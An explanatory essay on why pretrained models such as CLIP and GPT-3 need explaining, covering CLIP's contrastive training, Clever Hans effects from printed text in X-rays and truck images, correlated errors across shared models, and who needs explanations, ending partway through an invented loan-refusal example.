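# Why large pretrained models such as CLIP and GPT-3 need explaining, and how it is done

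## What CLIP and GPT-3 are, how others build on them, and what an explanation is

CLIP and GPT-3 are neural networks made by OpenAI. GPT-3, introduced in 2020, continues a piece of text. CLIP, introduced in 2021, scores how well a piece of text fits an image. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to improve the network's outputs on a large set of examples. OpenAI trained each model once, at great cost, on broad data from the internet, and other people then used the models in ways OpenAI had not planned. A network trained and reused in this way is called a *pretrained model*. It is also called a *foundation model*, a name that comes from the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

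Nobody wrote the weights of CLIP or GPT-3 by hand, so nobody can look up the reason for an answer the way a programmer looks up a line of code. People who build on someone else's pretrained model know even less about it, because they did not choose its training data. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, try to recover those reasons.

### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers of fixed size. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tried several image encoders in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The best was a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small squares (*patches*) and combines information across them. The text encoder works in a similar way on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A last step gives both embeddings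 the same number of entries, 768 in the best version, and scales each to length 1. CLIP's *similarity score* is found by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a better match.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They gathered the pairs with 500,000 search queries, mostly common words and article titles from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. At first they trained a network to write each image's caption, but it learned slowly because the text beside web images varies widely. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its text.

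A batch holds N = 32,768 pairs. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity score of image i with text j. The N scores sᵢᵢ belong to real pairs, and the other N² − N, about 1.07 billion, belong to mismatches. The training loss, the number that training tries to push down, is the average of two terms:

L(images) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

L(texts) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log ( exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

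L = ( L(images) + L(texts) ) / 2

The fraction inside the first logarithm is a *softmax*, which turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It gives the probability of the right text for image i among all the texts in the batch. The negative logarithm of this probability is close to zero when the probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability falls. L(texts) does the same with the right image for each text. This is the *contrastive loss*. τ is the temperature, and dividing by a small τ stretches the differences between scores. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07 and was learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable above that.

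CLIP's training loss is low when an image matches its true caption better than it matches the 32,767 other texts in the batch. Any feature of the image that helps with this can lower the loss, whether it is the animal in the foreground or a logo in the corner, so describing the scene correctly is one of several ways to reach a low loss. Much of the work on explaining CLIP is aimed at finding out which features the model uses.

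After training, CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, using categories the user chooses. This is called *zero-shot* use. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and the user supplies three captions. The similarity scores below are invented but realistic, and the multiplier is 100.

| Caption | Similarity score | Score × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 88.0% |
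| a photo of a wolf | 0.25 | 25 | 11.9% |
| a photo of a bicycle | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

To get the last column, subtract the largest scaled score from each of the three, which leaves 0, −2 and −7. Their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.0009, with a sum of 1.136, and 1 divided by 1.136 is 0.880. Without the multiplier the same scores would give 34.3%, 33.7% and 32.0%, so the apparent confidence owes a lot to the temperature. It also depends on the list of captions. Delete the wolf, and the dog's probability climbs to 99.9% while its similarity score stays at 0.27. (Had this been a training batch of three, the photograph would have added 0.13 to the sum in L(images) with the dog as its true caption, and 7.1 with the bicycle.)

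The wording of the class names also affects accuracy. "Boxer" can mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and the text encoder can't tell which from the name alone. Radford and colleagues found that putting the name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in 1,000 categories. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly, matching a well-known earlier network trained on the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled images. It did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours and counting objects.

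### How GPT-3 continues text

GPT-3 has a simpler task than CLIP. At each position in a text, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training lowers the average of −log p(actual next token | all earlier tokens). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages supplied about three fifths of the text, and the rest came from more selective web collections, books and Wikipedia. To produce a longer answer, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A paragraph from GPT-3 is therefore the result of about a hundred separate predictions, and anyone asking why GPT-3 wrote it has to decide which of those predictions to explain.

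Users steer the model through the *prompt*, the text it continues. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only an instruction. A *few-shot* prompt adds worked examples, typically 10 to 100, the number that fits in the 2,048 tokens the model can take in. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% accuracy with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

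More examples do not always help. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. The examples presented the task as filling in a blank, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the model needs several of them to recognise the pattern. They deliberately chose terms that leave open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

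Brown and colleagues tried to remove their benchmarks' test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in. Retraining was too expensive, so they estimated how the remaining questions affected the model's scores and kept the model.

### Ways of building on a pretrained model

A *downstream model* is a classifier, product or study that somebody builds on a pretrained model. Zero-shot use takes the least work, since the builder only writes captions for CLIP or an instruction for GPT-3. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the input, works for GPT-3 but not for CLIP, whose inputs have no place for them.

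Builders who have labelled images often train a linear layer on CLIP's frozen embeddings. "Frozen" means that CLIP's own weights stay as they are. The layer holds one weight per embedding entry for each class, multiplies, adds, and picks the class with the highest total. Zero-shot CLIP has the same form, as Radford and colleagues point out, except that the weights for each class are simply the embedding of its caption. This allows a direct comparison on the same embeddings. On average the captions did as well as a linear layer trained on four labelled images per class, and on ImageNet as well as one trained on 16. With all the labelled data, the linear layer won on most datasets by 10 to 25 points. (Machine-vision papers call such a layer "few-shot" when the labelled images are few. It is a different thing from GPT-3's few-shot prompt, since here somebody does train new weights.)

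*Fine-tuning* changes the model most, because the builder continues training its weights on data for one task. Brown and colleagues say this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They warn that a large model trained on narrow data can learn accidental patterns in those data.

What an explanation must cover depends on how the builder adapts the pretrained model. When a builder only writes prompts, the pretrained model does nearly all of the computation. A linear layer is easy to read, but the 768 quantities it weighs have no names, so reading it explains little. After fine-tuning, the weights differ from those that earlier researchers studied, and an explanation of the original model may no longer apply. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* argues that adaptation usually changes little and most of the resulting system's behavior comes from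 the pretrained model, so the harms that users encounter will depend heavily on that model's internal properties, including any flaws that downstream models inherit. Tracing a particular harm still requires separating the pretrained model's contribution from the builder's, which the report describes as an unsolved technical problem.

### Published weights and API access

OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. It never published GPT-3's weights, and customers used that model through an API, an internet interface that takes a prompt and returns text while the model stays on OpenAI's computers. This difference in access determines which explanation methods outsiders can use.

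| Method | CLIP, with its weights | GPT-3, through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input and compare outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Use the exact scores or probabilities | Yes | Only those the provider returns |
| Compute gradients | Yes | No |
| Read or alter internal activations | Yes | No |
| Look up the training examples | No, OpenAI kept them private | No, OpenAI kept them private |

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input or an internal number changes slightly, and many heatmap methods need it. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. As the bottom row shows, having CLIP's weights does not help anyone find out which of the 400 million training pairs it learned something from.

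The second row depends on the provider's policy, which has changed. GPT-3's original interface could return token probabilities. In 2023, when OpenAI was steering customers towards a chat interface, its *GPT-4 API general availability* listed those probabilities among the features the chat interface still lacked. More recently, a user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quoted the error message to expect from GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." (Logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities, and a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.) If the same rule holds for the newer GPT-6 family, outsiders will get only the text of the answer, without probabilities, from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists as unable to run with reasoning switched off.

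### Where the two models stand in 2026

OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024 and offered davinci-002 as a replacement for the largest. Applications that called the old model by its standard name switched to the new one automatically, but customers with fine-tuned versions had to fine-tune again. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page later listed shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for davinci-002 and 23 October for its fine-tuned versions. By November, davinci-002 was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns, presumably because it had already been shut down. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6 models as replacements. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. That leaves prompting as the usual way to build on its models.

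OpenAI has retired GPT-3, so nobody outside the company can now rerun a GPT-3 experiment from 2021 to check an explanation of the model's answers or try a better method on them. Researchers can still rerun CLIP experiments because OpenAI released the model's weights, which give the same embeddings today as they did then.

However, CLIP has stronger successors. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders from Google DeepMind with published weights. With image encoders of the same type and resolution, CLIP classifies 68.3% of ImageNet images correctly zero-shot and SigLIP 2 classifies 78.2%; the largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%. CLIP's loss uses a softmax over the whole batch, while SigLIP 2's loss classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or not. In the dog example, each caption's probability would therefore stay the same if the wolf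 caption were deleted.

CLIP's original training data were almost all English. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) selected image-text pairs in more than 300 languages and trained CLIP on them from scratch. Earlier attempts at multilingual training had made the model worse in English. This one did too at the size of OpenAI's largest vision transformer, but in a bigger model the added languages raised English ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. The paper also details the selection procedure, which OpenAI had only outlined, so outsiders can at least study how the training set was made. New variants keep appearing, such as *CLIP-FMoE* (2026).

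Most people now encounter a CLIP-type encoder as part of a language model that answers questions about images. Tschannen and colleagues built such a system in the usual way. They froze a SigLIP 2 image encoder, attached it to Gemma 2, a Google language model with two billion parameters, and trained the language model on 50 million examples of tasks such as captioning, reading text in images and answering questions. Citing earlier work, they note that freezing the encoder loses essentially no quality. The language model receives a picture only as the encoder's output, here 256 embeddings, so it cannot recover details that the encoder lost. Explaining a wrong answer about a photograph may therefore require explaining the encoder.

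### What counts as an explanation

An explanation, in this field, is something a person can understand (such as a sentence, a picture or a short list of numbers) that shows why a model produced a certain output, or why it tends to produce outputs of a certain kind. Anyone explaining a model must first choose which output to explain. For CLIP, it is usually the similarity score between one image and one caption. Explaining why a photograph scores 0.27 with "dog" does not by itself explain why "dog" scored higher than "wolf". For GPT-3, the output may be the probability of a single token or of a whole answer.

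A *local* explanation covers one output, such as the score for one photograph paired with one caption, while a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour across many inputs, such as which image features generally raise the score for "dog". A few local explanations can suggest a global one but cannot establish it, because another image may get its score differently.

Most explanations of CLIP and GPT-3 are *post hoc*, meaning that someone applies a separate method to the finished model. A typical result is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image by how much they contributed to the score. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. For example, a concept bottleneck is a classifier that first scores named concepts such as "striped" or "has wings" and then decides from those scores alone, so people can read the reasons for every decision. But when CLIP supplies the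 concept scores, those scores also need explaining.

The most important distinction is between *faithful* explanations, which identify what actually produced the output, and *plausible* ones, which people find convincing. In an invented example, an archivist sorts old postcards with CLIP, and one card scores 0.27 for "a postcard of a harbour" and 0.22 for "a postcard of a market". One explanation attributes the harbour score to the masts and the water, and the archivist finds it convincing. Another attributes the score to the word PORT, printed in small letters along the edge. When the archivist covers the masts and the water, the harbour score falls only to 0.26. When the archivist covers only the word, it falls to 0.20, and the card moves to the markets. The first explanation was plausible but not faithful, because the result depended on the lettering. The archivist now also knows that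 CLIP may misfile harbour cards without a printed name.

Asking people which explanation they prefer measures only plausibility. To test faithfulness, one has to change the thing the explanation names and watch the output, as the archivist did. Even this can mislead, because few training images look like a postcard with a grey rectangle on it, so the rectangle itself may shift the score. With GPT-3, an explanation can even more easily be plausible without being faithful. It gives fluent reasons when a user asks for them, but its training rewarded likely text, and nothing in that training tied a stated reason to the computation behind the answer.

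## How a flaw in one pretrained model reaches everything built on it

The archivist's harbour card landed in the right pile because CLIP responded to the printed word PORT. Anyone else who builds on CLIP gets the same embeddings, and so the same response to print, whether the pictures show harbours, trucks or lungs. Researchers call a right answer reached for a wrong reason a *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do sums but was reacting to the body language of the people around it. A Clever Hans effect in a pretrained model can spoil many tasks at once, rather than the one task a single-purpose classifier was trained for, while the tests run by people building on the model look fine.

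### Why a good test score can hide the flaw

Suppose a hospital trains a linear layer on a pretrained model's embeddings to detect a lung disease. For simplicity, suppose the embedding has only two entries, *d*, which is 1 if the lungs show a shadow, and *m*, which is 1 if the X-ray carries a printed mark. All the ill patients in the hospital's collection happen to come from a clinic that prints the mark, and all the healthy ones come from clinics that don't. The shadow and the mark then predict the disease equally well. If the pretrained model represents print strongly and shadows faintly, the mark is easier to use, and training might produce the score *d* + 3*m* − 2, where a positive score means "ill".

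| Patient | *d* | *m* | Score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with the mark | 1 | 1 | 2 | Ill (right) |
| Healthy, without the mark | 0 | 0 | −2 | Healthy (right) |
| Healthy, with the mark | 0 | 1 | 1 | Ill (wrong) |
| Ill, without the mark | 1 | 0 | −1 | Healthy (wrong) |

The hospital follows normal practice and keeps a fifth of its images for testing. Those images come from the same clinics as the rest, so they contain only the first two kinds of patient, and the classifier scores 100%. Testing on a different fifth gives the same result, because the other two kinds of patient are missing from the whole collection. They turn up after the hospital has started using the classifier.

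The pretrained model correctly detects the mark on the X-ray, and a strong response to print would be useful for sorting scanned letters. This response becomes a flaw when print is correlated with the answer in a builder's data, and the makers of the pretrained model can't foresee every task in which that will happen.

### X-rays matched by their printed annotations

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found this problem with real X-rays. (The paper was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, where several of them work.) They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. They trained a linear classifier on its frozen embeddings to separate COVID-19 cases from other chest X-rays.

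COVID images were scarce early in the pandemic, so researchers merged collections, as Kauffmann and colleagues did. They used 2,597 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all from a single hospital and all negative because they were taken by 2015. Another 342 positive and 193 negative images, taken in many places, came from a public collection on GitHub. The test set had 70 positive images, all from GitHub, and 70 negative images, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub.

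| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positives among the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH only | 100% | 0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a classifier labels correctly. The classifier caught about 91% of the positives. It wrongly labeled about 10 negatives as positive, all of them from GitHub. Those errors were about 40% of the 25 GitHub negatives but only about 14% of all 70 negatives, so the easy NIH images raised the overall score. In the training set, the NIH supplied 2,552 of the 2,720 negatives. With a test set in those proportions, the same classifier would have scored even higher, at about 94%.

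The 40% error rate is imprecise because it comes from only 25 images. With 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 59%. The difference between this rate and 0 errors in 45 is much harder to attribute to chance.

To find the source of the errors, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to examine PubMedCLIP itself. BiLRP divides the similarity between two images among pairs of patches, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, much of the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images, and little came from the diseased lungs.

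The classifier inherits this directly, as one can see by writing its score in terms of similarities:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ ⟨Φ(x), Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + θ

Φ(x) is PubMedCLIP's embedding of the new X-ray and Φ(xᵢ) its embedding of training X-ray i. The angle brackets mean the same multiplying and adding as in CLIP's similarity score. Training sets the constant θ and the weights αᵢ, which are positive for COVID images and negative for the others. The classifier labels an X-ray as COVID if its score is above zero. The score therefore depends on how closely the new X-ray resembles the training X-rays, as measured by PubMedCLIP's embeddings.

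Heatmaps of the finished classifier fit this account. Its negative predictions relied on marks in the upper right corner, where NIH images have them. GitHub negatives have different marks in other places, so the classifier lacked this cue and wrongly labelled many of them positive.

This evidence is incomplete because Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase the annotations and run the classifier again, the test the archivist did with the postcards. The two collections also differ in age and in the number of hospitals they come from, which may explain some of the false positives. For trucks, however, Kauffmann and colleagues did change the images.

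### Trucks, fish and factory parts

ImageNet has eight categories of truck, and some of its garbage-truck photographs have a small text logo in the lower left corner. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the eight categories on embeddings from the original CLIP with an older type of image encoder. They did the same with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned without text by matching altered copies of the same photograph. For comparison, they used an ordinary network trained on labelled images. They then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test images.

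| Network | Original images | With the logo added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, five feature maps removed | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Ordinary labelled training | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP performed best of the four networks on the original images, but adding the logo made it perform worse than the ordinary one. It made 78 errors on the altered images, and in 43 of them it mistook some other truck for a garbage truck. Such mistakes made up less than 15% of the errors for the other networks.

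The repair in the second row is the strongest evidence in the study, because it changes the suspected cause inside the model. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. A feature map is a grid of internal values that shows where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Removing one map raised accuracy on the logo images to 83.8%, and removing five or ten restored it to 85.0%. Removing twenty lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, presumably because the extra maps were also useful.

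Photographs of fish often show an angler holding the catch. When the task was to classify 16 kinds of fish, all three networks trained without category labels responded more to the person than to the fish, and CLIP responded to faces in particular. On fish photographs with people in them, reweighted so that a person's presence no longer helped identify the species, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins, from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR, from 86.5% to 83.8% for CLIP, and from 86.2% to 84.2% for the ordinary network.

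Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. CLIP's contrastive loss rewards responding to logos and faces because they often identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is enough to do this. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

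Their last case shows that even improving the data can make a system less accurate. PatchCore, a system for spotting manufacturing defects, uses a pretrained network to compare patches of a new image with patches from flawless products. Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which removes fine grain. PatchCore's average F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its score for toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64. Blurring every image before training and use raised the average to 0.96. This kind of failure is not limited to pretrained models, since the share of defects missed by a simpler detector with no pretrained network also rose, from 4% to 26%.

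Builders can correct a flaw in their own classifiers, but each of them has to find and correct it again for every new task. Kauffmann and colleagues would rather correct the pretrained model once. That requires its makers to know about the flaw and to think a new version is worth the cost. OpenAI decided against retraining GPT-3 after the bug in its training text because of the cost.

### One model or many

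One repair can help every downstream model only if they all use the same internal mechanisms. The Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model" treats whether they do as an open question. It sorts questions about such a model into *what*, *why* and *how*, and GPT-3's ability to add small numbers illustrates all three. To learn what the model can do, researchers give it many sums and check the answers. To learn why it gave a certain answer, they look for causes in the data, such as the words of the prompt or the sums in its training text. To learn how it adds, they look for the internal steps and check whether these amount to addition or only match it in the cases tried so far.

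Answers to the last question could build on one another. Suppose researchers have found the steps a model uses to add, then give it a word problem about apples. If the same steps are active, they have also learned something about how the model handles word problems, and have more reason to trust it with new ones. Otherwise, they should doubt that the model had a general grasp of addition.

The report calls the underlying difficulty the *one model–many models* problem. A pretrained model may use a few general mechanisms for everything, in which case explaining them would explain most of its behaviour. Or it may be more like a large collection of specialised models stored together. GPT-3 could add numbers and translate English into French, and it seems unlikely that the same parameters did both. To the extent that a model is such a collection, an explanation found in one task may not help explain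 another, and researchers must study every adaptation separately. The report leaves open where real models lie between these extremes.

The experiments with trucks and X-rays offer a little evidence of a shared mechanism, since print swayed both CLIP and its descendant PubMedCLIP on pictures that have almost nothing else in common. The fish photographs are a reason for caution, because someone who had studied only the trucks would have looked for logos there and missed the faces. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested their repair only on trucks. Removing the same kind of feature maps from PubMedCLIP might or might not have corrected the X-ray classifier. Removing them might also ruin a classifier that has to read road signs.

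With GPT-3 the problem arises even within one task. A user who wants to know whether a film review is favourable can add "Her sentiment towards the film was" or "My overall feeling was that the movie was" and let the model finish the sentence. GPT-3's accuracy differed between such prompts. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) also varied the worked examples in few-shot prompts and their order, and accuracy ranged from near chance to near the best results then known. A builder who tested only one prompt would therefore have known little about how well others worked. Accuracy varied partly because GPT-3 was biased towards certain answers whatever the question, such as the one that appeared last in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the question with "N/A", and correcting for it raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

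*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, by Abid, Farooqi and Zou, reported another kind of flaw the same year. When they gave GPT-3 the beginning of a sentence about Muslims, 66% of its continuations involved violence. Adding favourable adjectives to the prompt reduced this to 20%, still more than for other religious groups. A company that used GPT-3 to write product descriptions would never have noticed this bias, and one that used it to write stories for schools might have noticed only if its test prompts mentioned religion.

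Both results come from a model that OpenAI has since retired, and neither number predicts how GPT-6 behaves. A more pressing question today is what happens when many organisations depend on the same few models, or on models that make the same mistakes.

### Whether shared models fail the same people

A person whom one bank's software wrongly turns down can go to another bank. If the other banks' software makes the same mistake, there is nowhere to go. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenization* and measure it as a ratio:

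H = (share of people whom all k models fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here fᵢ is the share of people whom model i fails. The denominator is the share whom all the models would fail if their errors were independent. In one example from the paper, two models each fail two people out of four, so with independent errors both would fail a given person with probability 1/4. If both models fail Alice and Bob, the observed share is 1/2 and H is 2. If they fail different people, H is 0.

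Bommasani and colleagues expected models that share components to fail the same people more often. To test this for shared training data, they trained classifiers to predict different things about the same people, such as whether somebody has a job and whether they have health insurance. Within some sets, the classifiers all learned from the same records. Within others, each learned from separate records drawn from the same pool. Error rates were nearly identical either way, so accuracy alone would not have shown that errors usually fell on the same people more often when the classifiers shared records.

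Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities in three ways: with a linear layer on CLIP, by fine-tuning CLIP, and from scratch with no pretrained model. Contrary to their expectations, the classifiers trained from scratch had the most homogeneous errors. They suspect that these classifiers picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training protected the others from this. A linear layer on CLIP gave more homogeneous errors than fine-tuning did. They saw the same pattern with RoBERTa, a language model, although there they could compare only groups of people.

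Later papers have not always distinguished between the two findings. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for the idea that shared components, including a shared foundation model, make exclusion worse. The cited experiments support that idea for shared data but showed the opposite for CLIP.

Systems from different companies can also fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) draws on a three-year audit of nine commercial systems, three for each of three tasks: recognising facial emotions, spoken commands, and the sentiment of a text. When the best system for a task got an input wrong, there was often a roughly even chance that both of its competitors did too.

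Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. There, sharing a base architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with about 7. More accurate models agreed more in their errors even when they shared neither, so a builder who switches to another company's model may still see many of the same errors.

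This matters to companies that use one language model to grade another. A grader that shares a model's mistake marks it as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason. A different kind of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models make correlated errors, even with the vendors' higher-tier models. Its data could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

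But errors can coincide without any shared flaw. For example, two unrelated models might take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each gets every easy question right and guesses correctly on half of the hard ones. Each fails 25% of the test, so independent errors would coincide on 6.25% of the questions. Instead, the models fail together on a quarter of the hard questions, which is 12.5% of the test. H is therefore 2, as it was for Alice and Bob.

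Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They also point out that analysts can infer difficulty only from which questions the models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the analysis attributes the shared errors to difficulty. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when compared only with each other, and the correlation appeared only after models from other companies were added. In the larger and more varied dataset, some shared structure remained, and it matched who had made the models and which family they belonged to. This is about the best evidence there is that language models inherit errors from common ancestors,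 but it does not show how many of their errors are inherited.

Even where errors coincide, the harm depends on the setting. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But when the simulation then filled a fixed number of jobs, the applicants who found work did better with a single shared model, because the favoured ones had several offers and could choose the firm they liked best. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do, because that depends on the number of jobs.

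This reply works for hiring but not for medicine, where a missed diagnosis frees no place for another patient. Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in sharing an algorithm that applies to medicine too, because discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm than when it emerges from the interaction of many. Likewise, a flaw in CLIP can reach thousands of products, but researchers need to find it only once rather than separately in each product.

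### Whether subgroup tests would be enough

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that builders don't need explanations and should simply test their models on many subgroups. Kauffmann and colleagues found the 40% false-positive rate by splitting their test results by source, which takes only a spreadsheet.

Builders should test a classifier separately on subgroups of the data, and doing so would have stopped the COVID classifier, but somebody has to think of the right subgroup first. Kauffmann and colleagues could split the results because they had merged the two collections themselves and knew which one each image came from. A hospital that downloads a ready-made dataset may not know its images' sources. BiLRP needed neither those labels nor a particular diagnosis to test. Few builders would think to compare images of trucks with and without a logo in the corner. Earlier researchers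 had used explanation methods to notice the garbage-truck logo in ordinary image classifiers.

That history also limits what the study can prove, because Kauffmann and colleagues knew about the logo and the two sources of X-rays before they began. They showed that an explanation can reveal a flaw without labels for the subgroup. But it might not have led someone with no prior suspicion to the flaw, because that person would have had to look at the right pairs of images and recognise the problem in them.

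Subgroup tests can also come out clean when individuals fare badly. Suppose that Alice belongs to one group and Bob to another, and that each group has one other member, whom both models judge correctly. Every model then fails exactly half of each group, and a comparison of groups finds nothing wrong, although Alice and Bob fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues saw this in census data, where errors piled up on the same individuals while a comparison by race showed almost no effect. Finding such people takes records that follow each person from one company to the next, and privacy rules often stand in the way. (A heatmap of one decision would not reveal the pattern either, though it might give Alice a reason to contest hers.)

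Finally, a subgroup test shows where the errors are but not what causes them. A builder who knows that the classifier does badly on GitHub negatives could collect more of them, crop the corners of every image or switch to another pretrained model, but would have no reason to pick one fix over the others. Kauffmann and colleagues could repair CLIP's truck classifier because they had CLIP's weights, knew that text was the problem and could find the feature maps that responded to it. They still needed an ordinary accuracy test, on trucks with a logo, to learn that removing five maps was enough and removing twenty was too many.

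## Who asks for explanations, and what the law requires

People who ask why a model gave an answer often have different needs, and the law covers only some of them. For example, the list of feature maps that Kauffmann and colleagues used to repair the truck classifier would be useless to a patient whom the COVID classifier had wrongly labelled as infected.

### The parties and their questions

A developer debugging a model wants to know the cause of an error in enough detail to fix it. The explanation can be technical, and it can occasionally be wrong, because a fix based on a wrong explanation will fail the next test.

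A scientist who uses a model's outputs as data needs a global explanation of what those outputs measure. Suppose a political scientist has a language model score 50,000 speeches for hostility and then compares regions. If the model scores a dialect as hostile, the regional difference is an artefact. Explaining the score of one speech would not show whether this had happened across the dataset.

Some scientists also hope to learn about the world from a model. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, discuss this for medical imaging. If a model's explanations are consistent across patients with the same disease and match those of independent models, they are more likely to reflect the disease itself. But such agreement can mislead, because several models trained on the same merged collections as the COVID classifier might all rely on the printed marks.

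A professional, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has to decide whether to rely on one particular answer. The useful explanation is one that looks different when the model is wrong. Doctors also need to justify what they do. Baxter and Germani argue that medicine is so uncertain that a right decision is more a matter of having the right justification and following guidelines than of always being correct. (Whether explanations actually improve such decisions is a question for experiments on users.)

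A person refused a loan or a job wants to know whether the decision was based on correct facts, what they could change, and whether they have grounds to object. An auditor checks how a system treats many people, and a regulator decides whether a company broke the law. Both need evidence that the company cannot manipulate in its own favor.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists regulatory, scientific, industrial, developmental and social reasons for wanting explanations. The industrial reason is that explanations may increase customers' trust. A company with only that aim gains from any convincing explanation, even an unfaithful one.

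### One refused loan

In an invented example, Mara applies online for a loan of €8,000. The bank sends her form and three months of bank statements to a vendor. The vendor's software puts them into a prompt, and a language model made by a third company returns a score from 0 to 100. Mara scores 54, and the bank automatically refuses anyone below 60.

| Party | Question | Can learn | Cannot learn |
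|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | What would have got me the loan? | Her own data and the reasons the bank sends | Whether those reasons produced the score |
| Loan officer handling her complaint | Should I overrule the score? | Her file, the score, and any reasons the model writes | Whether the written reasons match the computation |
| Bank | Can we defend this refusal? | How the score changes when the bank edits an application | The vendor's prompt and the model's weights |
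| Vendor | Why did our product give this score? | The prompt, and the score under any other wording | The weights and the training data |
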